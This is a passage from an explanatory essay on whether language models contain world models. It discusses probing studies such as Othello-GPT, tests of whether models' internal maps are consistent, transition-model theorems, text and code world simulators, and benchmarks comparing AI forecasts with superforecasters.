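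Their remedy is to treat everything the network generates as an intervention and learn only from what happens next. In training, the network predicts what the expert would do and then makes its own choice. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training program penalises the network if it gave that action a low probability. The episode continues from the network's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. It requires an expert who is present to respond to the network's mistakes. Recordings alone aren't enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a choice the expert never made.

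The two sets of experiments are compatible because their experts started with different knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' expert had to find out how the variables were connected, and the recordings included every result it relied on. Ortega and colleagues' expert knew where the prize was before the recording began. Text contains both kinds of expert. A laboratory notebook shows how a chemist reached her conclusion, while a doctor may write "This is pneumonia" in a letter without mentioning the crackle he heard in the patient's chest. A network trained on such letters can write the same sentence when nobody has examined the patient, and then continue as if someone had. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the input already contains most of what the expert knew, as it would if the X-ray report were attached.

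### Which parts of "you must act to know" survive

Someone usually has to take an action before anyone can learn what it does. Observed frequencies can be enough if the learner also knows what led people to act as they did, such as the soil in the potato fields, but often nobody has recorded this. The learner doesn't have to be the one who acts, however. A reader can learn as much from an honest report of the agronomist's trial as the agronomist learned from running it. Sutton is right that a network never acts during pretraining, but that doesn't show that the network can't learn the effects of actions.

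The slogan is much more accurate about things that nobody has tested or written down. A network may have learned from text how to run a spraying trial, but if a new strain of blight appeared last week, somebody has to spray some fields to find out whether the old spray still works. Lampinen and colleagues' agents needed to experiment in every episode, and they did badly when they could only watch. A language model with access to a computer can test a program that nobody has seen before and act on the result, even though the model's weights stay the same.

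An agent that acts must also distinguish what it did from what it observed. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction by treating actions as the agent's choices, never as evidence about the world. Next-token prediction treats every token alike. A chat system marks which words came from the user, so a network could learn to give its own words less weight. But training on other people's documents gives it little practice at this, because it wrote none of them.

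## Is there a model of the world inside the network?

A network might produce the right text by keeping track of the situation the text describes, or by using many learned word patterns that usually lead to the same answer. Researchers often can't tell which from the output alone, so they also look inside networks, mostly with a tool called a *probe*.

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from that list, such as which square a chess piece stands on. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, record the activations, train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The network's weights don't change. A *linear* probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it finds only information that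 the network encodes in a simple form. A *nonlinear* probe is itself a small neural network. It can find more, but it may perform some of the computation that researchers credit to the network.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To test for this, researchers *intervene* by altering the activations so that the probe gives a different answer. They then let the network finish its calculation and check whether its output changes to match.

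### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network they called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps the opponent's discs in a line between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so it takes some care to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

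Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. They gave it no description of the board or the rules, such as that C4 is next to B4 or that discs change colour. They trained one version on about 110,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the tournament version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network after removing every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

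They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate for the layer where the probe did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Its random weights scramble the list of moves but preserve some of the information in it, so a probe can still do better than guessing. Training therefore accounts for the fall in the probe's error rate from 25.4% to 1.7%.

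For the intervention, the researchers chose a square in a position partway through a game and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They did this in five successive layers, because later layers would otherwise use the unaltered information about earlier moves and partly undo the change. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the network used the board to make its predictions, they should now fit the altered board, even though the list of moves had not changed.

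With the edit, the network's predictions matched the altered board much more closely. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The researchers also tried boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where the network can't have been recalling what usually came next in its training games. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

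Linear probes did poorly in this study, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe worked much better when it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty instead of black, white or empty. It was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75%. The network predicts Black's move on one turn and White's on the next, and the rule is the same for both, so it's simpler to keep track of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues could then edit the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which worked as well as the more elaborate method.

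They also found that, from about halfway through a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board. This wouldn't happen if the network always worked out the board first and the legal moves second. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a shortcut might be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

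Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the claim that predicting sequences can teach a network only which symbols tend to go together. It's also an unusually easy case, because the moves determine the board completely, the board has only 64 squares, and random play covers an enormous variety of positions. Hardly any of this is true of ordinary writing.

### Larger models, larger worlds

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

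In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of the real world in Llama-2 models, which are trained on ordinary text. They reported that linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures and events, from the models' activations as they processed the names. An earlier study, which Li and colleagues discuss, found that the language model BERT arranged colour names in a way that resembled a three-dimensional colour space. These findings answer part of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. A network trained only on text can represent orange as lying between red and yellow, although nothing in that arrangement would enable it to pick out an orange object.

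Other experiments concern things that the text never states. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a network on programs that move a robot around a grid, each preceded by examples of the grid before and after the program runs. A probe could recover the robot's positions partway through a program, which the training data left out. Adam Shai and colleagues trained small networks on sequences from a random process that moves between hidden states. An observer can't be sure which state the process is in, but can work out the probability of each. The researchers could read this set of probabilities, called a *belief state*, from the activations with a linear probe. A network that predicts well therefore sometimes represents both the most likely answer and its uncertainty about the source of the text.

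All of these represent a state, such as where Paris is or where a robot stands. City coordinates alone aren't enough to work out how long a drive will take or what happens if a road is closed.

### Valid turns and an impossible map

A network can make excellent predictions without representing the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

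For their main experiment, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on the true street map, which has 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", but no map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from routes that wandered at random.

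By the usual tests, all three networks did very well. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and 97% of the first network's complete routes for journeys it hadn't been trained on were the shortest available. The researchers then added harder tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the network should allow the same directions afterwards. If two routes lead to different places, it should identify which later directions are possible from only one of them. The researchers also introduced detours, replacing about one turn in ten with the possible turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The destination could still be reached after every detour.

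| Training routes | Next turn possible | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same place treated as the same | Different places told apart | Arrives despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest in traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | at least 99% |

The first two rows show why a successful probe isn't enough to establish that a network has a model of the world. A probe could read the taxi's location more than 90% of the time, yet the predicted directions depended heavily on the route the taxi had taken to get there.

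Vafa and colleagues also drew the street maps that the networks' routes implied, using real streets wherever they fitted. Even the map from the network trained on random routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. To see whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

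When Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Othello networks, the results differed sharply between the two versions. The version trained on random games treated identical boards the same way 98% of the time and handled detours. The version trained on tournament games almost never treated identical boards the same way, and replacing one move in ten left only about 5% of its games valid.

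A network trained only on shortest routes doesn't learn what lies down the other streets, just as a person who always took those routes wouldn't. Random routes and games include choices that no sensible driver or player would make. The networks trained on them also had far more data, which could account for some of their advantage. But the network trained on routes in traffic had over ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes and was no more coherent, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that agents learned to experiment from recordings only if the recordings were varied enough. Most human writing is probably closer to the tournament games than to the random ones, since people rarely write down choices that nobody would want to make.

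The number of layers in the network also matters. The network trained on shortest routes had 12. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the Manhattan experiment with 48 layers, each half as wide, which keeps the number of weights about the same. The deeper networks did substantially better, while widening the networks barely helped. Following a taxi takes many steps of updating, and a shallow network has few layers in which to do them. The researchers also left out journeys that needed longer planning than the training routes, because a network that plans badly might output an impossible turn for that reason alone. Some of the shortest-route network's failures may therefore reflect its small number of layers or poor planning. The other two original networks were much larger and already had 48 layers, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain the impossible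 streets in the random-route map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies the same test to networks that learn to predict several tokens ahead, because the test can detect broken routes that a check of single turns would miss.

Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in commercial language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle that had enough clues to settle the answer. But when given two sets of clues that left exactly the same arrangements open, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the figures are out of date. The test is still useful because it checks whether a model treats descriptions with the same meaning the same way.

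### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that could make Kepler's predictions had also learned Newton's law.

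A network with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. For new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers reasoned that a scientist who understands gravity needs only a little data to solve a related problem. So they trained the network further on a few examples in which the answer was the force on a planet. If the network had already represented what Newton's law requires, it should have easily learned to predict the other forces. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the others badly.

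They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that its answers followed. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One formula that fitted the network's answers was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. Other samples of solar systems gave other formulas, none of them sensible. The same search found the correct law when the researchers applied it to a predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

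This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but you can tell almost nothing about that mass from the planet's position, because a light planet follows nearly the same orbit as a heavier one. This doesn't explain the failure in our own solar system, though, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that only their direction and relative strength mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and you can work out the masses from their paths. That network did no better, and in its formula the force fell off exponentially with distance.

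The network didn't need Newton's law to predict the orbits, because the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another and Kepler's laws were enough. Training on text could favor learning Newton's law if the text covered tides, falling apples and spacecraft as well as orbits, since one law would help predict all of them. The experiment didn't test this, but it does show that a network can train on billions of tokens and predict a sequence almost perfectly without learning what produced it.

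### Many small rules

Vafa and colleagues suspect that the orbit network relied on rules that each work for a narrow range of cases, rather than on a general law. Their experiments on Othello suggest how such rules arise. They took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The output boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the real boards. The networks seemed to have kept "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training required.

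They also cite two studies that looked at the calculations directly, one in an Othello network and one in language models doing arithmetic. Both found "bags of heuristics", many local rules that together are usually right, rather than a single general procedure. One such rule in Othello might be that if a particular square was played just after its neighbour, the neighbour's disc has probably changed colour.

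These findings are compatible with the earlier probes, which read the board almost perfectly. A large enough collection of local rules can compute a correct board, and the interventions show that the network then uses it. But local rules are a poor foundation for new tasks, and a network that represents the board for one purpose can fail to rely on it for another. When given small new datasets whose answers depended only on the board, the networks often gave different answers for identical boards. Learning to predict Othello moves first made four of the five network designs more consistent, but it made no difference to the transformer, the design behind most language models.

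This makes the question one of degree. A network with a hundred rules about Othello has a worse model than one that applies the rules of the game, but it still has more than a table of which moves tend to follow which.

### Must a capable agent contain a model?

One could study this question without looking inside networks, by asking what an agent would need to behave well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however the agent was built.

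The environment has a finite number of states. Taking an action in one state leads to another state with some fixed probability, P. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal might be to reach a certain state on the next step, or to reach it eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, such as finding the key, then opening the door, then reaching the garden. The number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. The agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*.

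The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot sometimes manages to push open a stiff door, and you want to know how often without watching it try. You offer it two ways to succeed:

- press a red button, and then have the door open at most 60 times in the next 100 attempts;
- press a blue button, and then have the door open more than 60 times in the next 100 attempts.

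If the door usually opens about 70 times, a competent robot will press blue. You then ask again with 61 in place of 60, then 62, and so on. At around 70 the robot will switch to red, so you can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. If you do this for every state and action, you get the whole transition model without having to examine the robot's insides.

An imperfect agent might switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has an error of at most

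√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an event has a probability of one half and an agent has a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

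The proof assumes that the environment has a short list of states, which real environments don't have, and that the agent sees everything relevant, which it rarely does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the situation and to agents that choose partly at random. For the latter, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimate is less precise. The paper also shows that the agent can be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

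Richens and colleagues prove that agents concerned only with the next step are an exception, because their choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Their main theorem also gives no useful guarantee for goals of depth one in general. This helps to explain the taxi networks, since reaching one destination is a goal of depth one and being good at it doesn't require an accurate map. The proof also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed to build a model, not that the agent uses a model when it plans.

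The theorem therefore doesn't show that language models contain models of the world. To apply it, someone would have to show that a particular system reliably achieves long sequences of goals in some environment, and it would then follow that the system contains a model of that environment. Sutton might welcome this conclusion, because the proof extracts the kind of transition model he thinks an intelligent agent needs. But the proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned, so an agent that acquired its skills by reading would have to contain the model too, as would one that learned by trial and error.

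### What should count as a world model?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for models that predict how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

Sutton uses "model" only for a transition model, but he doesn't mean a detailed simulation of physics. 胡 reports that Sutton called that idea of a world model extremely narrow in his Shanghai lecture. Patel accepts that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. But he argues that refusing to call what they have a world model defines the term by how people think one must be built, when it should depend on what the model can do.

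This objection is fair against anyone who argues that a network can't have a world model because it never acted during training. It doesn't apply to Sutton's definition, which concerns what a model predicts. A transition model is still a transition model whether an engineer wrote it by hand or a network learned it from a library. Like Sutton, Richens and colleagues distinguish a model of how actions change the environment from a representation of the environment's current state. They put Othello-GPT and the maps of space and time in the second category.

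If a world model is any internal representation of how some domain is arranged, networks trained only on sequences can have one. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, and larger language models represent at least some geography and history. Sutton's claim that language models only mimic people who have world models is false under this definition.

Vafa and colleagues set a stricter test. The model must be coherent, which means it treats two descriptions of the same situation alike and keeps working after an unexpected turn. The Othello network trained on random games passes, but the one trained on tournament games and all the taxi networks fail to some extent. We therefore can't tell from a network's success at predicting its corpus whether it has a coherent model, and fluent output is too weak a test to prove that it does.

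Sutton's definition is the strictest about actions, but Othello-GPT comes closer to meeting it than Richens and colleagues' classification suggests. You can add any legal move to the list of moves, run the network, and read from its activations which discs have flipped. The network in effect predicts what the move does, and it learned to do this without playing a game. It doesn't use the prediction to choose moves that would help it win, because it was never trained to win. Passive prediction can therefore produce a transition model of a small world with fixed rules. Sutton wants a model to answer whether someone will be happy in a new job. Nobody has a probe for that question, so the evidence for that kind of knowledge has to come from what language models predict in words.

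## Can language models predict what will happen?

Sutton claims that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model. They ask it what will happen, wait or run the action, and compare its prediction with the result. They have mainly tested predictions about the effects of actions in a game or on a computer, and about public events that took place after the model's training data ended.

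### Turning on the tap

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games, each built around a piece of common sense or elementary science. The model received every object in the game and its properties, an action, and usually the rules, and had to write out the game's next state. In one game, a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The action directly changes the sink from off to on, and the cup then fills with water even though the player hasn't touched it.

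When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of actions (77.1% at best) than on what followed from them (49.7% at best). It handled most on-off properties well. Its mistakes were concentrated on properties that needed arithmetic, such as temperature, or common sense, such as a camera's aperture.

Without the rules, GPT-4 still predicted 54.1% of the changed states correctly. Much of its success therefore came from what it had learned in training. Its best score on the follow-on effects without the rules was only 24.4%.

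Four of the researchers tried the task themselves and averaged 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored about half. The sample came from the five games on which GPT-4 did worst, so it overstates the usual gap. The researchers also calculated that a simulator that is right 59.9% of the time would get through ten steps without an error less than 1% of the time. This matters if the model has to imagine all ten steps in advance, but an agent that sees the real result after each step can correct itself.

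GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers have since trained networks specifically for this task. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) first trained a network of only 1.5 billion weights to imitate a larger model's answers. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the network based on how well its predicted state matched the game's real next state.

| Network | Correct when nothing changes | Correct when something changes | Overall |
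|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small network scored almost as well as GPT-4 overall, but mainly because it had learned to recognise actions that change nothing. When an action did change something, the network's prediction was still wrong two times out of three. Any single score for this kind of prediction can hide the same weakness, because most actions leave most things unchanged.

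Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict which items on a web page would change after a click. Its score, which accounted for both missed changes and invented ones, rose from 49.9% after imitation to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. They then built an agent that predicted the results of several possible clicks before choosing one. With the better predictor, the agent completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%, a small gain given the large improvement in prediction.

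Exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong, since two different descriptions of the same page can both be right. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) instead counts a prediction as correct if a language model acting as judge can use it to tell the real result of an action from the result of a different action on the same page. An eight-billion-weight network trained for this beat the proprietary models in the comparison. It also beat a copy trained on the same data to do ordinary next-state prediction. One likely reason is that most of a page stays the same after a click, so a network trained to reproduce the whole page mostly learns to copy.

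The most recent systems cover more of what people do with computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an agent will see next in seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and a command line. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the sizes of the arrays that the computer will run out of memory. Before anyone runs a machine-learning program, *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what it will print and what kind of error it will produce.

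These are transition models in Sutton's strict sense, but they are not reliable everywhere. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained on interaction in text environments can keep track of a situation over many steps and help agents make safer decisions. But the benefit depended heavily on how varied the recorded behaviour was and how complex the environment was. Similarly, the taxi networks trained only on the shortest routes had trouble with detours.

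### Learning from the environment's replies

Ordinary pretraining on code teaches a network what programmers write, but it shows what programs do only in the occasional test or printed result.

In September 2025, Meta released Code World Model, a network that had also trained on a large number of records of code running. *CWM* (2025) describes two kinds. One shows an agent typing commands into an isolated computer and the computer's replies. The other shows Python programs running one statement at a time, with the values of the variables after each. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example in which a function adds 1 to its input. Slightly simplified, the record looks like this:

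| What runs | What the computer then holds |
|---|---|
| the function starts with the input 3 | x = 3 |
| `v = x + 1` | x = 3, v = 4 |
| `return v` | the function gives back 4 |
| `z = f(3)` finishes | z = 4 |

The network is still trained to predict the next token, but the computer calculated the 4 in the second row, so the recorded token is also the observed outcome. Meta placed this phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning, on the theory that a network is better prepared to learn to write code if it can already predict what code does. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, reports experiments that support this theory, in which networks trained with these records did better on later programming tasks than networks trained without them.

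Code World Model's network learned from actions that had already been recorded, whereas *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) has the network take actions itself. The network starts from situations in recordings of an expert, tries its own actions, and learns to predict what the environment shows afterwards, without any reward. The paper presents this as a preliminary training stage that requires few resources and lets the network adapt faster when it later learns to choose actions. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduces the method without the expert. The network attempts each task four times, and the researchers use three action-result pairs from its best attempt as training examples.

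We can't tell from the loss function whether a network is being pretrained or learning from experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that a record of interaction is a sequence of tokens like any other, and a network can learn from it through the same next-token training. It learns a policy by predicting the action tokens, and it learns what actions do by predicting the observation tokens.

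The origin of the data is a better guide to whether a model learns from experience. Code World Model is like Lampinen and colleagues' passive learner, which studied experiments that someone else had run. A network trained on its own early experience has acted, seen the result and corrected its prediction. That meets all three conditions for knowledge gained from experience: the prediction is about the agent's own stream, it depends on what the agent does, and the agent can check it. Sutton would still object that there is no reward and that the process stops when training does. But by his own theory an agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions without reward, as the Horde robot did. So the network does learn from experience during training, using an algorithm that Sutton says cannot make this possible.

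### Scoring a forecast

A game or a computer can be reset and tried again, but most of what people want to know about the future can't. For public events, researchers ask for a probability, wait, and usually compute the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

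Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares predictions for the November 2026 US Senate elections from the company's *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, with prices on the betting site Polymarket. These are the chances each gave the Democrat in four states on the day before the vote. All four Democrats won.

| State | Superforecasters | Brier score | Polymarket | Brier score |
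|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Kansas | 55% | 0.203 | 53% | 0.221 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Average | | 0.120 | | 0.169 |

Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it naturally drew attention to races like these. The averages over all 16 races it scored were closer together, at 0.086 and 0.101. These figures assume that the Democrat also won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished.

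The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the loss used in pretraining, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probabilities. But it compares those probabilities with what happened in Iowa, rather than with the recorded token.

### Level with the superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are more often about one-off events.

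In April 2026, superforecasters still clearly led on the market questions, scoring 80.3 points to the nearest AI's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had also overtaken them on market questions. The institute added that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, and that no superforecaster had answered its questions since 2024.

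Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses that last point. The AI systems kept improving, but the human scores came from forecasts that people made once, mostly alone, in July 2024. Superforecasters do better in teams and when they can revise their answers. The paper also questions whether the systems are forecasting at all. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994).

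A market price summarizes what people think will happen. An AI that copies it is therefore doing just what Sutton says language models do, so his contrast between people's opinions and events can be measured. In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) did this in *The Copier Line* by calculating what an entrant would score by returning the price it had been shown. On ForecastBench's scale, a perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% earns 50.

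| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The plain models had no search tools. They did barely better than a coin flip without the price, and although they improved when given it, they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

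Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. When tested separately, both beat the market price by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers separate tests fair because other people had singled out those two beforehand. The evidence that the best AI system's forecasts contain information the market price doesn't is therefore suggestive. It is about as strong as the evidence for the superforecasters, who have only 57 settled market questions. If a critic requires AI to beat the crowd, very few people would meet the same standard.

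### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having its professionals and bots forecast at the same time. In the spring 2026 round, it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and gave the professionals three days for each question and the bots an hour and a half. The score compares how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 means a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

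The team of the ten best bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team scored −0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places.

Bots have also begun to win open competitions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to people who had not been on board. Jeffrey Liang, who is based in Texas, built the winning bot alone in less than 150 hours and beat four startups with over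 $15 million between them.

The human entrants in the Cup were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind, partly because he now thinks judgment gained from living in the world matters less to forecasting than he had supposed. People often use that judgment in place of research they don't have time to do. An AI can do such research, for example by reading Ethiopia's election results in Amharic or following the Vatican's newsletters for signs of the Pope's travel plans.

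### Where the skill comes from

A pretrained network is only one part of each system that achieved these successes. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

Pretraining gives a model the ability to read all this and a lot of background knowledge, such as how often governments fall or central banks surprise people, but it can't supply last week's news. That probably explains much of why the plain models did poorly on market questions, and a person who had been out of contact for a year would struggle in a similar way. How recent a model's knowledge is still matters when it can search. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could not rule out that one recent model did well on its tests because it had been trained closer to the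 events. Such a model could benefit without knowing any outcomes, since knowing who and what has been in the news helps it search for the right things.

Metaculus runs its own bots with a standard prompt and different models. Comparing them with other bots gives some idea of what more elaborate programs around a model add. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these simple bots came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best came eighteenth out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate programs. Letting a model reason for longer helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. The effect of search was less clear. Among bots using the same older model, the one with the usual news search scored higher than the one with no research, but the difference could have been due to chance.

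Developers can also train a network on outcomes. They give it questions that have already been settled, with only the information available beforehand, and reward it according to its Brier score. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues did this with a network of 14 billion weights and about 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically from news. On new questions, the average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.193, which was not significantly different from the score of OpenAI's much larger o1. Its probabilities matched the actual frequencies of events more closely than o1's did.

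This training directly addresses Sutton's complaint about ground truth, because the reward depends on what happened, not on a rater's judgment. The model learns from outcomes it observes but doesn't influence, since its forecast of the oil price doesn't change the price. Training also starts with a network that already makes sensible guesses, which is what Patel claimed pretraining is useful for. Startups do something similar without changing any weights. They give a bot a snapshot of past data, see how well it forecasts, change its instructions and run it again on the same question. A human forecaster couldn't be retested this way because they would remember the answer.

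### If this, then what?

Most tournament questions are about events that don't depend on what the forecaster does. But Sutton's example of a question a model should answer is conditional on an action, namely whether you will be happy if you take a certain job. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats answering conditional questions well as one of the main abilities still to be shown. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on such questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

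As with the potato fields, even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. If a recession brings the opposition to power and then continues, a forecaster could correctly predict a weak economy after an opposition victory, even though the victory didn't cause it. No one can rerun an election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

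Both kinds of forecaster have also done badly at predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, at 5% for the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their underestimates and suggests they went wrong because the usual method starts from how often similar things have happened before, which works poorly when something has no precedent.

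### Relativity from the library of 1900

Sceptics often make the point about precedent more strongly by claiming that a language model trained on everything written up to 1900 could never have discovered the theory of relativity. This is a more specific version of Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about an AI that inherits the beliefs of its time.

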